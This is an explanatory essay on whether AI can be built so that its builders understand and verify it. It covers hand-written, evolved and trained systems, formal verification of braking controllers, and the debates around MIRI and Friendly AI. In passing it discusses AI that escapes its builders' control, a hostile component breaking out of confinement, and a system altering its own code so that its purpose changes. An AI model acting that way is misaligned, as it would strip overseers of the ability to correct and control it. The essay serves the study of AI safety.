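# Could an AI be designed so that its builders understand and verify it?

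## What it means to understand and to verify an AI system

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of computing that builds machines for tasks that seem to require intelligence when people do them, such as recognising a face or driving a car. In some AI systems, programmers wrote the rules that the machine follows. Engineers made the strongest systems of the 2020s by setting up a training process that adjusted billions of numbers. Nobody can tell why such a system gives one answer rather than another simply by reading those numbers.

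That is tolerable in a program that recommends films, but less so where a mistake can kill somebody. Some researchers worry most about general AI, a system that could handle nearly any intellectual task, because it would act in situations where nobody had tried it. As early as 1977, the British cognitive scientist Margaret Boden asked for programs that are "intelligible and explicit". Her request appears in *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, a 2013 survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI.

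In a *transparent design*, somebody chose the parts and their roles so that a person can follow how the system reaches its conclusions. A system is *opaque* if even its owner can inspect every number in it without learning why it does what it does.

### Writing, evolving and training

A *hand-written system* is a program whose developers deliberately wrote its rules and data. The purest kind consists of statements in formal logic. Each statement has one exact meaning, so a reader can look for contradictions and trace any conclusion back to its premises. According to MIRI, engineers use logical methods widely in safety-critical fields such as medicine, and much less elsewhere.

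An *evolved system* comes from random variation and selection. A computer generates many candidate programs, scores each on the task, keeps the best, mutates and recombines them, and repeats the process. The score depends only on how well a candidate performs, regardless of how it works. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom the MIRI survey quotes, warned in 1998 that evolved programs are often long and full of irrelevant pieces, and that finding by hand the part that performs the task is laborious and sometimes almost impossible.

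A *trained network* is a neural network whose numerical weights result from repeated small adjustments that reduce its errors on data. The network is a large formula made up of simple units in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and passes on a number that depends on the sum. Training starts from random weights. For each example, the computer calculates the network's output, measures the error E against the right answer, and works out whether a small increase in each weight w would raise or lower E. It then replaces w by w − η·∂E/∂w, where η is a small number that sets the size of the step. If training goes well, the errors are small after very many steps. Where there is no right answer to compare with, as in driving, engineers score the outcome and adjust the weights to raise the score. In both cases the weights come from this process of adjustment, and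 nobody decides what a particular weight should stand for.

These categories overlap in practice because a hand-written program can contain a trained network. The way a system is made also doesn't settle how easy it is to follow. Even if 200 logical rules are easier to follow than a statistical model of the same size, MIRI leaves open how 100,000 rules would compare with a model of their size.

### Four things a builder might understand

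People use the word "understand" for four kinds of knowledge about an AI system, which causes a good deal of confusion because a builder can have any one of them without the others. Suppose a bank trains a network to decide on loans. Its engineers might understand the *learning procedure*, the usually short program by which the network acquires its knowledge. They might understand the *learned content*, which here is the weights that the procedure produced. They might know the reasons for one decision, such as the refusal of a particular applicant. Or they might know how the network behaves in all cases, for instance that it will never refuse a person whose income and debts match those of somebody it accepts.

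The most familiar gap is between procedure and content. *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) points out that fewer than 100 lines of code define a network that can learn to recognise objects, and that students come to understand those lines perfectly well. The trained network has millions of weights. Anyone can compute any quantity inside it, yet Lillicrap and Kording reported that nobody they knew felt they grasped how it told a cat from a dog. Methods for reading networks have improved since then, but the code and the weights remain separate objects of study. *Hyper-Representations* (2024), a study of large populations of networks, likewise separates what produced a network from its weights and from its behaviour.

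Readable content can still mislead the reader about what will happen. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) retells the case of a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and gave patients with asthma a *lower* risk. The pattern in the data was real because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively. If a hospital had used the model to decide whom to treat first, patients with asthma would have received less care and the pattern would no longer have held. Someone who reads "asthma lowers risk" might catch the mistake, but only if they know how hospitals treat these patients, which the model does not contain.

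An explanation of one decision may hold only for that decision. Lipton notes that a saliency map, which marks the parts of an image that most affected a network's answer, can look quite different after a single pixel changes. It is also possible to know how a system behaves in every case without knowing why. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, according to Lillicrap and Kording. A computer could play through all the games that a given program allows and establish that the program never loses, even if its owner had no idea what strategy it followed.

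### Transparent in itself, or explained afterwards

Much of the later argument depends on Lipton's distinction between models that are transparent in themselves and models that someone explains afterwards.

Lipton describes transparency at three levels. At the level of the whole model, a person could work through every calculation from the inputs to the output in reasonable time. At the level of the parts, someone can explain in words what each input, weight and step means, as when one branch of a decision tree covers all patients with blood pressure over 150. At the level of the training algorithm, mathematicians can prove things about what training will produce. For simple linear models, they can prove that training arrives at a unique solution, even on data nobody has seen yet, but Lipton found no such guarantee for deep networks. This last standard is stricter than the one Lillicrap and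 Kording apply when they call the training code understood, because code can be easy to read even when its results are hard to predict.

Explanations after the fact (*post-hoc*, in Lipton's term) include pictures of what a network responds to, comparisons with similar cases, and accounts in words. They don't reduce performance, because they leave the model unchanged, but they can be plausible without being true. Lipton describes a system in which researchers trained one model to play a game and a second to put its strategy into words, using explanations from human players. The second model learned to sound like a human player, but nothing in its training tied its words to the first model's actual computation. People also give plausible explanations that are misleading. Lipton cites admissions officers who credited "leadership" for choices that often disguised racial or gender discrimination.

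A hand-written system is not automatically transparent. Lipton argues that a long enough list of rules, or a deep enough decision tree, can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. A design is transparent only if a person can follow it at its actual size, which is a stricter requirement than being written in words.

### Testing, inspection and proof: a braking rule

People can check whether a system is safe in three broad ways. *Testing* means running the system and watching what happens. *Inspection* means that a person examines how it works. *Formal verification* is a mathematical proof that, for every input the proof covers, the system meets its *specification*, an exact statement of what it must or must not do.

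A vehicle drives straight towards a stationary obstacle. Its speed is v, its distance from the obstacle is d, and its brakes give it a constant deceleration a. A written rule applies the brakes fully as soon as d falls to v²/(2a). This is the vehicle's stopping distance, because braking to a stop takes v/a seconds, during which its average speed is v/2. At 20 m/s with a deceleration of 5 m/s², the distance is 40 m. The specification is that the vehicle never reaches the obstacle while still moving.

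The proof follows a single quantity, the margin d − v²/(2a). Until the rule applies the brakes, the margin is positive, since the rule acts the moment it falls to zero. Once the brakes are on, d shrinks at the rate v. The speed falls at the rate a, so v²/(2a) shrinks at the rate 2v·a/(2a), which is also v. Both terms shrink equally fast and the margin stays where it was. When the vehicle comes to rest v is zero, the margin is simply d, and so d has not fallen below zero. No particular speed entered the argument, which is why it covers all of them. (The bumper may end up just touching the obstacle. A designer who wants a gap adds it to the distance.)

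*Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) proves a fuller version using a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a proof. The robot can steer along curves. Its computer makes decisions up to ε seconds apart, and the robot may accelerate at a rate A between them. This increases the safe distance by (A/a + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv). For the vehicle above, with a tenth of a second between decisions and an acceleration of 2.5 m/s², the extra distance is about 3 m.

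Suppose the programmer had instead written "brake when d falls to 2v". At 20 m/s this also gives 40 m, and at every lower speed it brakes earlier than necessary. A thousand test drives in a city, none faster than 20 m/s, would all end safely. At 30 m/s the vehicle needs 90 m to stop, but the faulty rule leaves only 60 m, so it hits the obstacle at about 17 m/s. Inspection would probably catch the error, because a reader who knows some physics would notice that v is not squared. An attempted proof would certainly fail. If the thousand drives were a fair sample, they show that the true crash rate under the same conditions is very likely below about 3 in 1,000, but they support no claim about other conditions.

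Testing has the advantage of using real brakes on a real road. A proof concerns a model of the vehicle, and Mitsch and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot establish that the model is realistic. If a wet road cuts the deceleration to 4 m/s², the correct rule still starts braking 40 m from the obstacle, and the vehicle hits it at about 9 m/s. The proof also assumes that the sensors report the distance correctly. *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* (2026) describes a simulated drive in which the estimated distance suddenly jumped, the software stopped tracking the obstacle, and braking began about half a second before impact.

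Careless assumptions can let a bad controller pass verification. *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic* (Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues, 2022) describes a controller that never brakes but still passes, because the model of the world lets obstacles move out of its way. Some assumptions are unavoidable, since no controller can stop for an obstacle that appears directly in front of a moving car. A written proof lists its assumptions, so people can check them one by one.

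A network trained for the same task has no such line to check. One braking controller in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) takes an estimated distance and a speed and outputs a braking command between 0 and 1. Its two layers have 400 and 300 units, with 120,000 weights between those layers alone. Training may have produced something close to v²/(2a), or something close to 2v, and an engineer could not tell which by reading the weights. With only two inputs, the engineer could plot the command for a fine grid of distances and speeds. This is not possible when the input is a camera image with thousands of pixels.

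Mathematicians can still prove things about a network without reading it, by calculating bounds on its output over whole regions of inputs. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) studied a written controller and a neural network for a car that follows another car. They proved that the written controller avoids collisions on trips of any length and for all permitted values of its parameters. They then trained a small network, with two layers of 16 units, which never crashed in 1,000 simulated runs behind a car that braked hard. Verification nevertheless found 11,059 regions of inputs in which the network chose an unsafe action, and simulations started from those regions produced 8,713 crashes behind a hard-braking car. A few dozen of these cases involved an artefact of the simulator's coarse time steps, but almost all the network's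 crashes persisted with finer steps. The 1,000 crash-free runs therefore gave little evidence about situations they had not covered.

The method is harder to apply to larger networks. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) studies an emergency-braking network that receives images, with the possible starting distances and speeds divided into 10,000 cells. Earlier work had left 3,868 cells undecided, neither proved safe nor shown to end in a crash. The new method settled 1,116 of them, some by an argument from the vehicle's physics that needs no analysis of the network, and 2,752 remain undecided. A few lines of algebra settle every cell for the written rule, but only because the rule is given a measured distance, while the network has to work out the distance from an image.

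Researchers disagree about what to do with this contrast. Some want to write general AI in clear, deliberate parts, so that its builders could do for the whole system what the algebra does for the braking rule. Others reply that any system able to cope with the world would be opaque, however people built it. Researchers in *interpretability*, the study of what goes on inside an AI system in terms people can use, hope to read networks after training or to train them to be readable. Still others would check only a system's outputs. These camps are divided on three questions: whether a system's *objective*, meaning whatever its choices are directed at, stays readable once the system learns its knowledge from data; whether readable programs can do what learned ones do; and how much anybody could prove about a design that people fully understood.

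## The case for an AI written to be understood

In 1977, Margaret Boden asked for programs that people could read, because she saw a danger that AI researchers would build programs they couldn't control. She compared them to the Sorcerer's Apprentice, who learned enough magic to make brooms do his chores but too little to stop them flooding the castle. In the passage that MIRI quotes, she asked whether some ways of writing programs would "keep control in human hands".

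Later writers on safety gave an engineering rationale for her request. John Fox argued in 1993 that many branches of engineering had moved beyond pure trial because they had strong theories of design, which let designers predict how a system would fail before building it. In 2000 Fox and Das proposed asking two questions about every design, "do they work?" and "do they work for good reasons?" The pneumonia model that treated asthma as protective would pass the first test but fail the second.

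### Friendly AI, 2001 to 2008

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute that became MIRI, applied this thinking to machines more intelligent than people. By "Friendly AI" he meant systems that make plans in the real world and whose actions benefit people without harming them. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) began by imagining perfect software, which its designers would know to be reliable for reasons they could easily explain to a non-programmer. He offered this as an ideal, not a forecast.

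Two of his requirements were severe. A Friendly AI must do the right thing without instructions for every possible situation, because nobody could write them all, so a long list of rules is not enough. Its safety also must not depend on its being stupid or misinformed, since he expected AI systems to keep improving until any such safeguard failed. That rules out relying on confining the AI. The builders therefore have to get the system's objective right.

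He illustrated what an objective is with a planet whose inhabitants fight over which side of the road to drive on. The Dexters want everyone on the right and the Sinisters want everyone on the left, but both want as few accidents as possible. They disagree only about which side is safer, which somebody could test. An AI that controls traffic there needs only the shared objective, and it can then direct cars to whichever side turns out to be safer.

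In a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) wrote that neural networks were opaque and hard to make transparent, because the people who spent decades refining them had not been thinking about long-term safety. Evolved code does what its user asks most of the time under test conditions, but it may also do something else. He feared that the field would develop mature, powerful techniques that combine into an unsafe AI but are useless for building a safe one. Researchers would then have to redo thirty years of work. He compared this to the millennium bug, which was expensive to fix because early programmers had not foreseen what later users would need.

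On this view, therefore, nobody can finish an AI first and add the safety afterwards. *Ghosts in the Machine*, an essay on the same theme, rejects the idea of a selfish machine with a conscience module that overrules its impulses. It argues that the program that computes the decision *is* the AI, so the conscience has to be that program. Yudkowsky ended the 2008 chapter by predicting that building a 747 from scratch would be easier than scaling up a bird or grafting jet engines onto it.

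### Trees, networks and three doubts

In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Bostrom and Yudkowsky make a more everyday argument for readable methods. They imagine a bank that uses machine learning to recommend mortgages and deliberately keeps each applicant's race from the system. Approvals of black applicants fall anyway. When somebody submits ten applications that human judges consider equally good, the system accepts the white applicants and rejects the black ones. Bostrom and Yudkowsky argue that if the system is a complicated neural network or an evolved program, it may be nearly impossible to find out why.

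A decision tree or a Bayesian network would be easier to audit. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows. Each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables that point to it. An auditor could follow an arrow from "former address" to "likely to default", read the probabilities, and discover that the system marks down people who were born or used to live in poor districts.

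The example works because the variables have names that mean something to the auditor. Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote the 2013 survey for MIRI, observed that a Bayesian network with hundreds of nodes that match no human concept may be no clearer than a large neural network. He recommended investing disproportionately in transparent methods and in ways to make opaque methods clearer, but he had three doubts about this advice.

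One was the question of scale. He added that a user can at least query a Bayesian network for the probability of a statement, which is not always possible with a set of logical rules. He wondered whether "logical" and "statistical" were the right categories, since a programmer can express the same probabilistic model of the world in either form. He also asked how much of a system's transparency depends on the system itself and how much on the display people use to view it. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, partly because its missile system had an unclear display.

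### The parts of the imagined design

Nobody has built a general AI to a transparent design. Its advocates use expected utility, a mathematical theory of choice, to explain what they want. In *Effability principle*, a page he last edited in 2017, Yudkowsky proposed that the more insight builders have into the deep structure of an AI's thinking, the more likely they are to align it, or make it pursue what they intend. He used expected utility as his example of such an insight.

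The theory divides an agent into a *world model*, which represents what is true and what would follow from an action, and an objective. The world model supplies P(o | a), the probability of outcome o if the agent takes action a. The objective is a utility function U, which assigns each outcome a number for how good it is. A *decision procedure* combines them. It calculates

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) · U(o)

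for each available action, adding up over all the outcomes, and takes the action with the highest total.

Yudkowsky's example is an agent that grabs at a piece of cheese and finds it too high. In a version with invented numbers, the agent's utility U is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it does not. The agent starts out 80% sure that the cheese is within reach. A grab succeeds 90% of the time if the cheese is within reach and never if it is not. Climbing on a box works 60% of the time in either case. The expected utility of grabbing is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, against 0.6 for climbing on the box, so the agent grabs and misses.

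The world model now changes by a known rule, Bayes' theorem, which reweighs each possibility by how well it predicted what happened. The probability that the cheese was in reach and the agent missed was 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, and the probability that the cheese was too high and the agent missed was 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. The chance that the cheese is in reach drops to 0.08/0.28, or about 29%. Grabbing is now worth about 0.26, so the agent fetches the box. Its behaviour has changed even though U is still what the designer wrote.

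Yudkowsky argues that without this division, a designer could easily conclude that every part of an AI, including its goals, must be open to change, or the machine would keep grabbing at the cheese forever. He says he has met that argument many times. A designer who makes the division can ask for a chess program whose goal of winning is fixed and readable while its judgement of positions improves beyond any human's.

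Because the parts and their connections are exact, people can also prove things about how the parts behave together. Suppose the agent could look at the shelf before acting without using any time or resources. In 80% of cases it would find the cheese in reach and grab it, and in the rest it would use the box. Its expected utility would be 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.84, compared with 0.72 without looking. For any objective, information obtained this way never lowers expected utility by the agent's own estimate, because the agent can still do what it would have done without looking and changes its action only when another now scores higher. A designer therefore doesn't need to write curiosity into the objective. Yudkowsky makes the same point about a machine whose only objective is paperclips, for which doing science would already be a useful strategy.

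Hardly anyone disputes the broader *understandability principle*, which holds that builders are more likely to align an AI if they know more about what goes on inside it. The effability principle is more contentious because it puts the effort into deep theory. Yudkowsky calls its main rival the supervisability principle. On that principle, builders should concentrate on matching the AI's behaviour to a person's as closely as possible, rather than on smaller internal pieces. People already know that the person's behaviour is acceptable and can compare the AI's with it directly, but nobody can check the internal pieces that way.

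### Which parts may stay opaque

The demand for a transparent design is narrower than it sounds. In 2013 Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser debated it with three sceptics: Holden Karnofsky, who was then assessing charities; Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher; and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. The transcript is Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014). Amodei asked whether a Friendly AI would be unsafe if it included a visual system that Google might one day sell, built by statistical learning from something like a neural network.

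Yudkowsky was "basically happy" to include a learning component, provided that engineers understood its learning algorithm, that it altered only its own separate store of data, and that it produced beliefs and made no decisions. He was even less worried about a component that suggests mathematical proofs. The rest of the system can check each proof, so the proof's source doesn't matter unless the component is a hostile intelligence capable of breaking out.

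He worried about components that produce *policies*, or courses of action, without passing through beliefs. One example is a search that tries out thousands of policies in simulation and keeps the one that did best. He worried most about such a policy if it could also alter the system's own code, because an error there could permanently change the system's purpose. He accepted opaque parts in the world model, but not in the objective or the decision procedure. A separate objection is that a system with that much learned knowledge might no longer count as readable.

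Amodei did not see why safety had to extend to the lowest level of a machine built from, say, eighty modules. Yudkowsky largely agreed with him about perception. Steinhardt made the more fundamental objection that the human brain has no small computational core and that hardly any of its decisions come from a single place. Yudkowsky agreed that there is no little man inside it. If competent minds generally work like that, an AI with a separate and legible decision procedure would have to be unlike the only general intelligence anyone has examined. Yudkowsky's comparison with the 747 implies the same, since an airliner is not much like a bird.

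### Deep Blue: a known aim and unpredictable moves

A readable design would still surprise its builders. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. As Bostrom and Yudkowsky explain, its programmers could not have stored a good move for every position, because there are far too many. The programmers were also not champions, and the moves they stored would have been no better than their own.

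They wrote a search instead. In outline, the program tries each legal move, each reply, each answer to that reply and so on to some depth. It scores the final positions and plays the move that leads to the best result the opponent cannot prevent. With about 35 legal moves in a typical position, a search of three moves by each side covers 35⁶, or about 1.8 billion, lines of play. To predict the program's next move, a person must either carry out the search or play chess as well as the program.

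Deep Blue's programmers could not say how it would answer a particular attack on its king. But Bostrom and Yudkowsky say the programmers had justified confidence that its moves would tend to steer the game into a position that the rules of chess define as winning.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky point out that a toaster's purpose exists only in its designer's mind, so a toaster with a cloth in it may start a fire. They argue that a general AI, which acts in thousands of unforeseen situations, needs a specification about consequences, something like "X such that the consequence of X is not harmful to humans". This works only if the machine itself works out the consequences of its actions. Nobody can check its behaviour in every situation, so verification means checking what it is trying to do. The braking rule could be verified by checking behaviour, which is easier, because only speed and distance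 mattered.

They admit that this puts an engineer in an awkward position, like that of a designer who promises that an aeroplane is very safe without knowing whether it will flap its wings or fill itself with helium. But they see no other guarantee that is possible for a general intelligence.

Chess is an unusually favorable example, though, because its rules supply a perfect world model and an exact definition of winning. Even so, Deep Blue could not search to the end of most games, so it relied on a score for unfinished positions. Its makers had tuned that score, and they trusted it largely because they had watched the program play. "Not harmful to humans" has no equivalent of checkmate, and making a program's objective perfectly legible would not make the program safer if the objective were wrong.

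### A circuit that nobody designed

Advocates of written AI think builders can't rely on selecting for performance to produce a readable design, because a performance score gives a readable design no advantage over an unreadable one that works equally well. Their best-known example is a hardware experiment at the University of Sussex, using a chip that software can rewire, which Thompson (1997) describes in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*.

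The chip had to distinguish a tone of 1,000 cycles a second from one of 10,000 by settling at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. Thompson let it use 100 of its 4,096 cells, in a ten-by-ten square. He supplied no clock or outside parts for timing. Each cell passes on a signal within a few nanoseconds, while one cycle of the tones lasts about 100,000 times as long. Thompson writes that many people thought the task was impossible.

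He began with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits. Each string specified the function and connections of all 100 cells. For every string, a computer configured the real chip, played it five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and measured the difference between the average output voltages for the two tones. The best string passed unchanged into the next generation. The computer produced the other 49 by recombining good strings and flipping an average of 2.7 bits in each.

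The best of the first 50 circuits put out a constant 5 volts. After 220 generations, the leading circuit more or less copied its input. By generation 2,800, its only remaining errors were rapid glitches on one tone, and the last stray spikes disappeared around generation 4,100. The run of 5,000 generations took two to three weeks, while Thompson worked on something else.

Then he tried to find out how the circuit worked. He traced every path of wires and cells that could lead to the output, and only about half the circuit was on such a path. To see which cells mattered, he had a program pick a cell at random, hold its output at a constant 0 or 1, and test the chip again. The program released the cell if performance suffered and left it fixed otherwise, then went on to another. This gave him the largest set of cells the circuit could do without.

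Some of the cells the circuit needed had no connected path to its output. Thompson concluded that they must be influencing their neighbours in some other way, perhaps through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling. The chip's designers had meant its cells to perform logic, but the evolved circuit relied on whatever electrical behaviour the cells' transistors happened to have. An engineer who applied logic perfectly to an accurate wiring diagram would therefore have predicted the circuit's behaviour wrongly.

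Thompson did not regard this as a defect. He wanted evolution to search beyond conventional designs, and he thought the resulting circuit was highly efficient. He was also not surprised that it lacked separate modules, because nothing in his encoding favoured them.

The experiment is one small case, and part of it does not carry over to trained networks. Those networks run on computers that do reliable arithmetic, so each unit influences the output only through connections that anyone can list. But training, like evolution, rewards the result, and any readability is a by-product. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI make this point in a chapter title, *Grown, Not Crafted*, in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the chapter's online material, they write that modern AIs, though they are code running on computers, are unlike handcrafted software and violate many assumptions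 that people make about human inventions. In 2008 Yudkowsky had contrasted the opaque methods with a Friendly AI that he hoped somebody would build. The newer phrase contrasts AI with traditional software instead, and implies nothing about whether anyone could still build a Friendly AI.

### Restricting the methods of construction

Computer security offers another argument for careful design from the start. People who need a secure program usually get one by limiting how programmers may write it. Accepting any program that works and trying to secure it afterwards is much less successful.

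The choice of programming language can make a large difference to what a reader can verify. A program a few lines long can take a whole number, halve it if it is even or triple it and add one if it is odd, and repeat until it reaches 1. Nobody has proved that this program stops for every starting number, although computers have confirmed that it does for every number up to 2⁷¹. It cannot be written in a language where every loop must declare, before it starts, how many times it will run. Every program in that language is certain to stop, and a reader can know this without looking at the program.

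Early choices can also do lasting damage. In the early 1970s, the designers of the C programming language marked the end of a piece of text with a zero instead of storing the text's length at the beginning. If the zero is missing, or the text is longer than the space set aside for it, a routine that copies the text without checking the available space overwrites whatever comes next in memory. Attackers were still exploiting the resulting errors decades later.

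Muehlhauser made the corresponding case for AI in the 2013 conversation. He said that engineers who write autopilot software choose a very different architecture from people who want to solve a problem efficiently with little effort, because the engineers need guarantees about what the system will not do. He also guessed that the fastest route to general AI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms", which implies that the restricted method he advocated would be slower.

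Steinhardt replied that the more technical work researchers do on safety, the later in the process developers can apply it. Building safety in from the start needs the least technical work, but it requires persuading whoever builds the AI to start over. Yudkowsky thought the order mattered more than Steinhardt allowed. In his view, designers who begin with a safe architecture know where in it any method will do. The idea of starting with any method that works and then looking for an architecture to put on top made him "suddenly much gloomier", though he accepted that individual pieces might be worth saving.

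He had a related reason for distrusting tests done at the end. After seeing a thousand good items drawn from a well-mixed barrel, he was willing to trust the next one. But when a machine has become far more capable than its testers, its situation and options have changed, so its next action no longer comes from the same barrel. For the same kind of reason, the faulty braking rule passed every drive in the city but failed at 30 m/s.

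The security examples show the limits of restriction. Declaring the length of every loop guarantees that a program stops, but not that its answer is correct. Each restriction secures the property it was designed for, and nobody has devised a language in which all programs are harmless. Restriction also takes a lot of work. Bowen and Hinchey, whom MIRI cites, reported in 1995 that engineers had applied formal methods to only about a tenth of IBM's CICS transaction software, a celebrated industrial use of those methods. Muehlhauser compared Friendly AI to a Mars probe, for which engineers combine proofs, tests and spare hardware, and Steinhardt objected that space is an unusually easy environment because there is so little in it.

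### Would a theory of ideal reasoning apply to real systems?

From 2013 MIRI tried to supply the missing theory. The search for effability largely motivated its "Agent Foundations" programme, which looked for exact accounts of good reasoning. One topic was *logical uncertainty*, or how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that take too much computation to check. An agent that cannot compute the trillion-trillionth digit of π should presumably give each possible digit a one-in-ten chance, but ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of what it knows. Another topic was how a system can reason reliably about computations like its own.

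In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, examined five of the results that MIRI thought most noteworthy. It recruited eight academics and four technical advisers, including Amodei and Steinhardt. One staff member also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda. Open Philanthropy judged that MIRI had made limited progress, comparable to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Its advisers generally did not think that solving these problems would be crucial for safety. They agreed most strongly that the work was unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers.

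Open Philanthropy called its judgement of the agenda's relevance tentative. Few people were qualified to assess the work, and Paul Christiano, the adviser who had thought about such questions longest, was also the most favourable. MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made progress, since they had little time for discussion. Despite its reservations, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000, and its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support* (2017) announced a renewal of $3.75 million over three years. The condition the advisers named has become more likely, because ten years later the strongest AI systems are all trained networks.

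*Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, an essay about MIRI under its former name, the Singularity Institute, predicts that a real AI based on MIRI's theories would have to stray far from the mathematics, and adds that the safety proof might be mistaken anyway. It illustrates the problem with AIXI, an idealized agent that considers every program that could be generating what it observes. AIXI gives a program of ℓ bits the weight 2^−ℓ, so a program ten bits longer gets about a thousandth of the weight, and it picks the action with the highest expected reward across all the weighted programs. No computer can do this, because there are infinitely many programs and no general way to tell which of them will ever produce an output, so researchers have built only toy versions. Yudkowsky himself warned in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* that the greatest danger in the field is that people decide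 too early that they understand it.

One reply is that a theory can guide engineers without describing what they build. Claude Shannon's theory of communication limits how many bits per second a noisy channel can carry without error. The limit is B·log₂(1 + S/N), where B is the range of frequencies and S/N is the ratio of signal to noise. A telephone line with a range of 3,000 hertz and a ratio of 1,000 can carry at most about 30,000 bits per second. Engineers can use this limit to decide what speed to aim for and when to stop trying for more, even though the formula doesn't describe how to build a modem. Critics of MIRI's programme answered that they knew of no AI system whose faults anyone had predicted or repaired with the help of an axiomatic theory of reasoning.

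Yudkowsky replies in *Effability principle* that the theory will apply to advanced systems whether or not anyone uses it to design them. Somebody who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each exchange and end up with the same goods and less money. *Coherence theorems* generalise this. They show that choices that are not self-defeating in some such way are consistent with maximising expected utility, for some set of probabilities and some utility function. Developers who remove self-defeating behaviour from an AI therefore push it towards making choices of this kind. Yudkowsky argues that if they do not write a utility function, they will probably get something like one anyway, and "you just won't know where it is".

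However, the theorems concern only a system's choices, so they don't show that it has the separate parts the transparent design calls for. A system could choose exactly as if it were maximising a utility function without storing that function in any component, just as a cyclist can balance without knowing the equations of motion. Expected utility would then describe the system's behaviour, but an engineer who inspected it would find no separate objective to read.

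## The case that any general intelligence would be opaque

A builder with the exact theory Yudkowsky wanted might still be unable to read the finished machine. A system that copes with the world has to know an enormous amount about it, and some researchers argue that this much knowledge is unreadable whether people write it down or a machine learns it. If they are right, avoiding neural networks would not have produced a readable AI.

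### Where is the fact that tyres are black?

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, put the argument as a dilemma in a 2025 comment on Cole Wyeth's essay *Glass box learners want to be black box* (2025). He asked whether the source code of a hand-written AI would contain facts such as "tyres are usually black".

If a programmer typed in everyday facts, such as that tyres are black, the code would become too complicated to follow because these facts have exceptions. Some kinds of tyre are not black, and a black one stops looking black when it is muddy. If nobody typed the facts in, the source code would have to contain a procedure for learning them. That procedure might be short and clear, but so was the one used to train GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020 and that Yudkowsky has always considered inscrutable.

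GPT-3 has 175 billion weights. Reading one every second without stopping would take a person about 5,500 years. A model with only 175,000 weights could be read in two days, but it would have fewer than nine weights to store everything about each of the roughly 20,000 words an average adult knows.

Byrnes is right that reading a learning machine's source code does not reveal what it has learned, but people might still find that out from the data it stores. The program behind a library catalogue contains no book titles, yet a librarian can look up any book because the program stores each record in a format its programmers chose. One reply to Byrnes was that researchers who did not yet know how deep learning would turn out could reasonably have hoped for a learning procedure that worked similarly, storing its concepts as data structures of a known kind, each with a known function, even if there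 were a billion of them.

Length alone does not make hand-written code unreadable. Engineers have written game engines, which simulate a physical world, and programs that simulate how an epidemic spreads through a civilisation. Perhaps no single person understands all of such a program, but people can find the part they need and change it. Sceptics answer that any model simple enough for people to interpret is too simple for general intelligence. The closest thing to a test of that claim is the Cyc project, in which people spent decades writing down common knowledge by hand.

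### A diagram without its names

A machine could store what it learns in a Bayesian network, the kind of diagram that helped the auditor in Bostrom and Yudkowsky's example trace the bank's decisions. In *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, Wentworth (2022) proposed a way to see how much that would help people understand the machine.

Wentworth starts with an easy-to-follow diagram of why a pavement is slippery. Arrows run from the season to the sprinkler and to rain, from both of those to a wet pavement, and from the wet pavement to a slippery one. He then replaces each name with a random string. The program that uses the diagram behaves as before, because its calculations never depended on the names, but the diagram is now much harder to read. The same mathematics could describe how the season affects a person's exercise and the temperature of their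 bedroom, how those affect their sleep, and how sleep affects the next day's work.

Wentworth thinks that interpreting a system means finding out what its internal parts correspond to in the world. Somebody who finds a node labelled "tree" still has to check that it tracks trees, just as they would for an unlabelled unit in a neural network, and he thinks people are no better at checking the labelled node. He even suggests that people may be lucky that neural networks are winning, because without names on the parts, a network's owners can't fool themselves into thinking they know what those parts mean.

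Much of the small diagram's meaning can still be worked out from its arrows, though. Suppose somebody has a list of the five names but doesn't know which node each belongs to. There are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 ways to assign them. The only node with no arrow coming in must be the season, the only one with no arrow going out must be the slippery pavement, and the only one with two arrows coming in must be the wet pavement. That leaves two ways to assign rain and the sprinkler, and the probabilities would probably settle which is right, because people use sprinklers more in summer. But this method requires a list of names, and a machine that had learned a billion nodes from data would probably have many that no word describes.

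Some labels are also better supported than Wentworth allows. If the bank's system takes "former address" from a box on the application form, an auditor can check where the entry came from. The same is true of any node that gets its values from a known source. His argument is much stronger for nodes that the machine introduced itself, and a general AI would need a great many of those.

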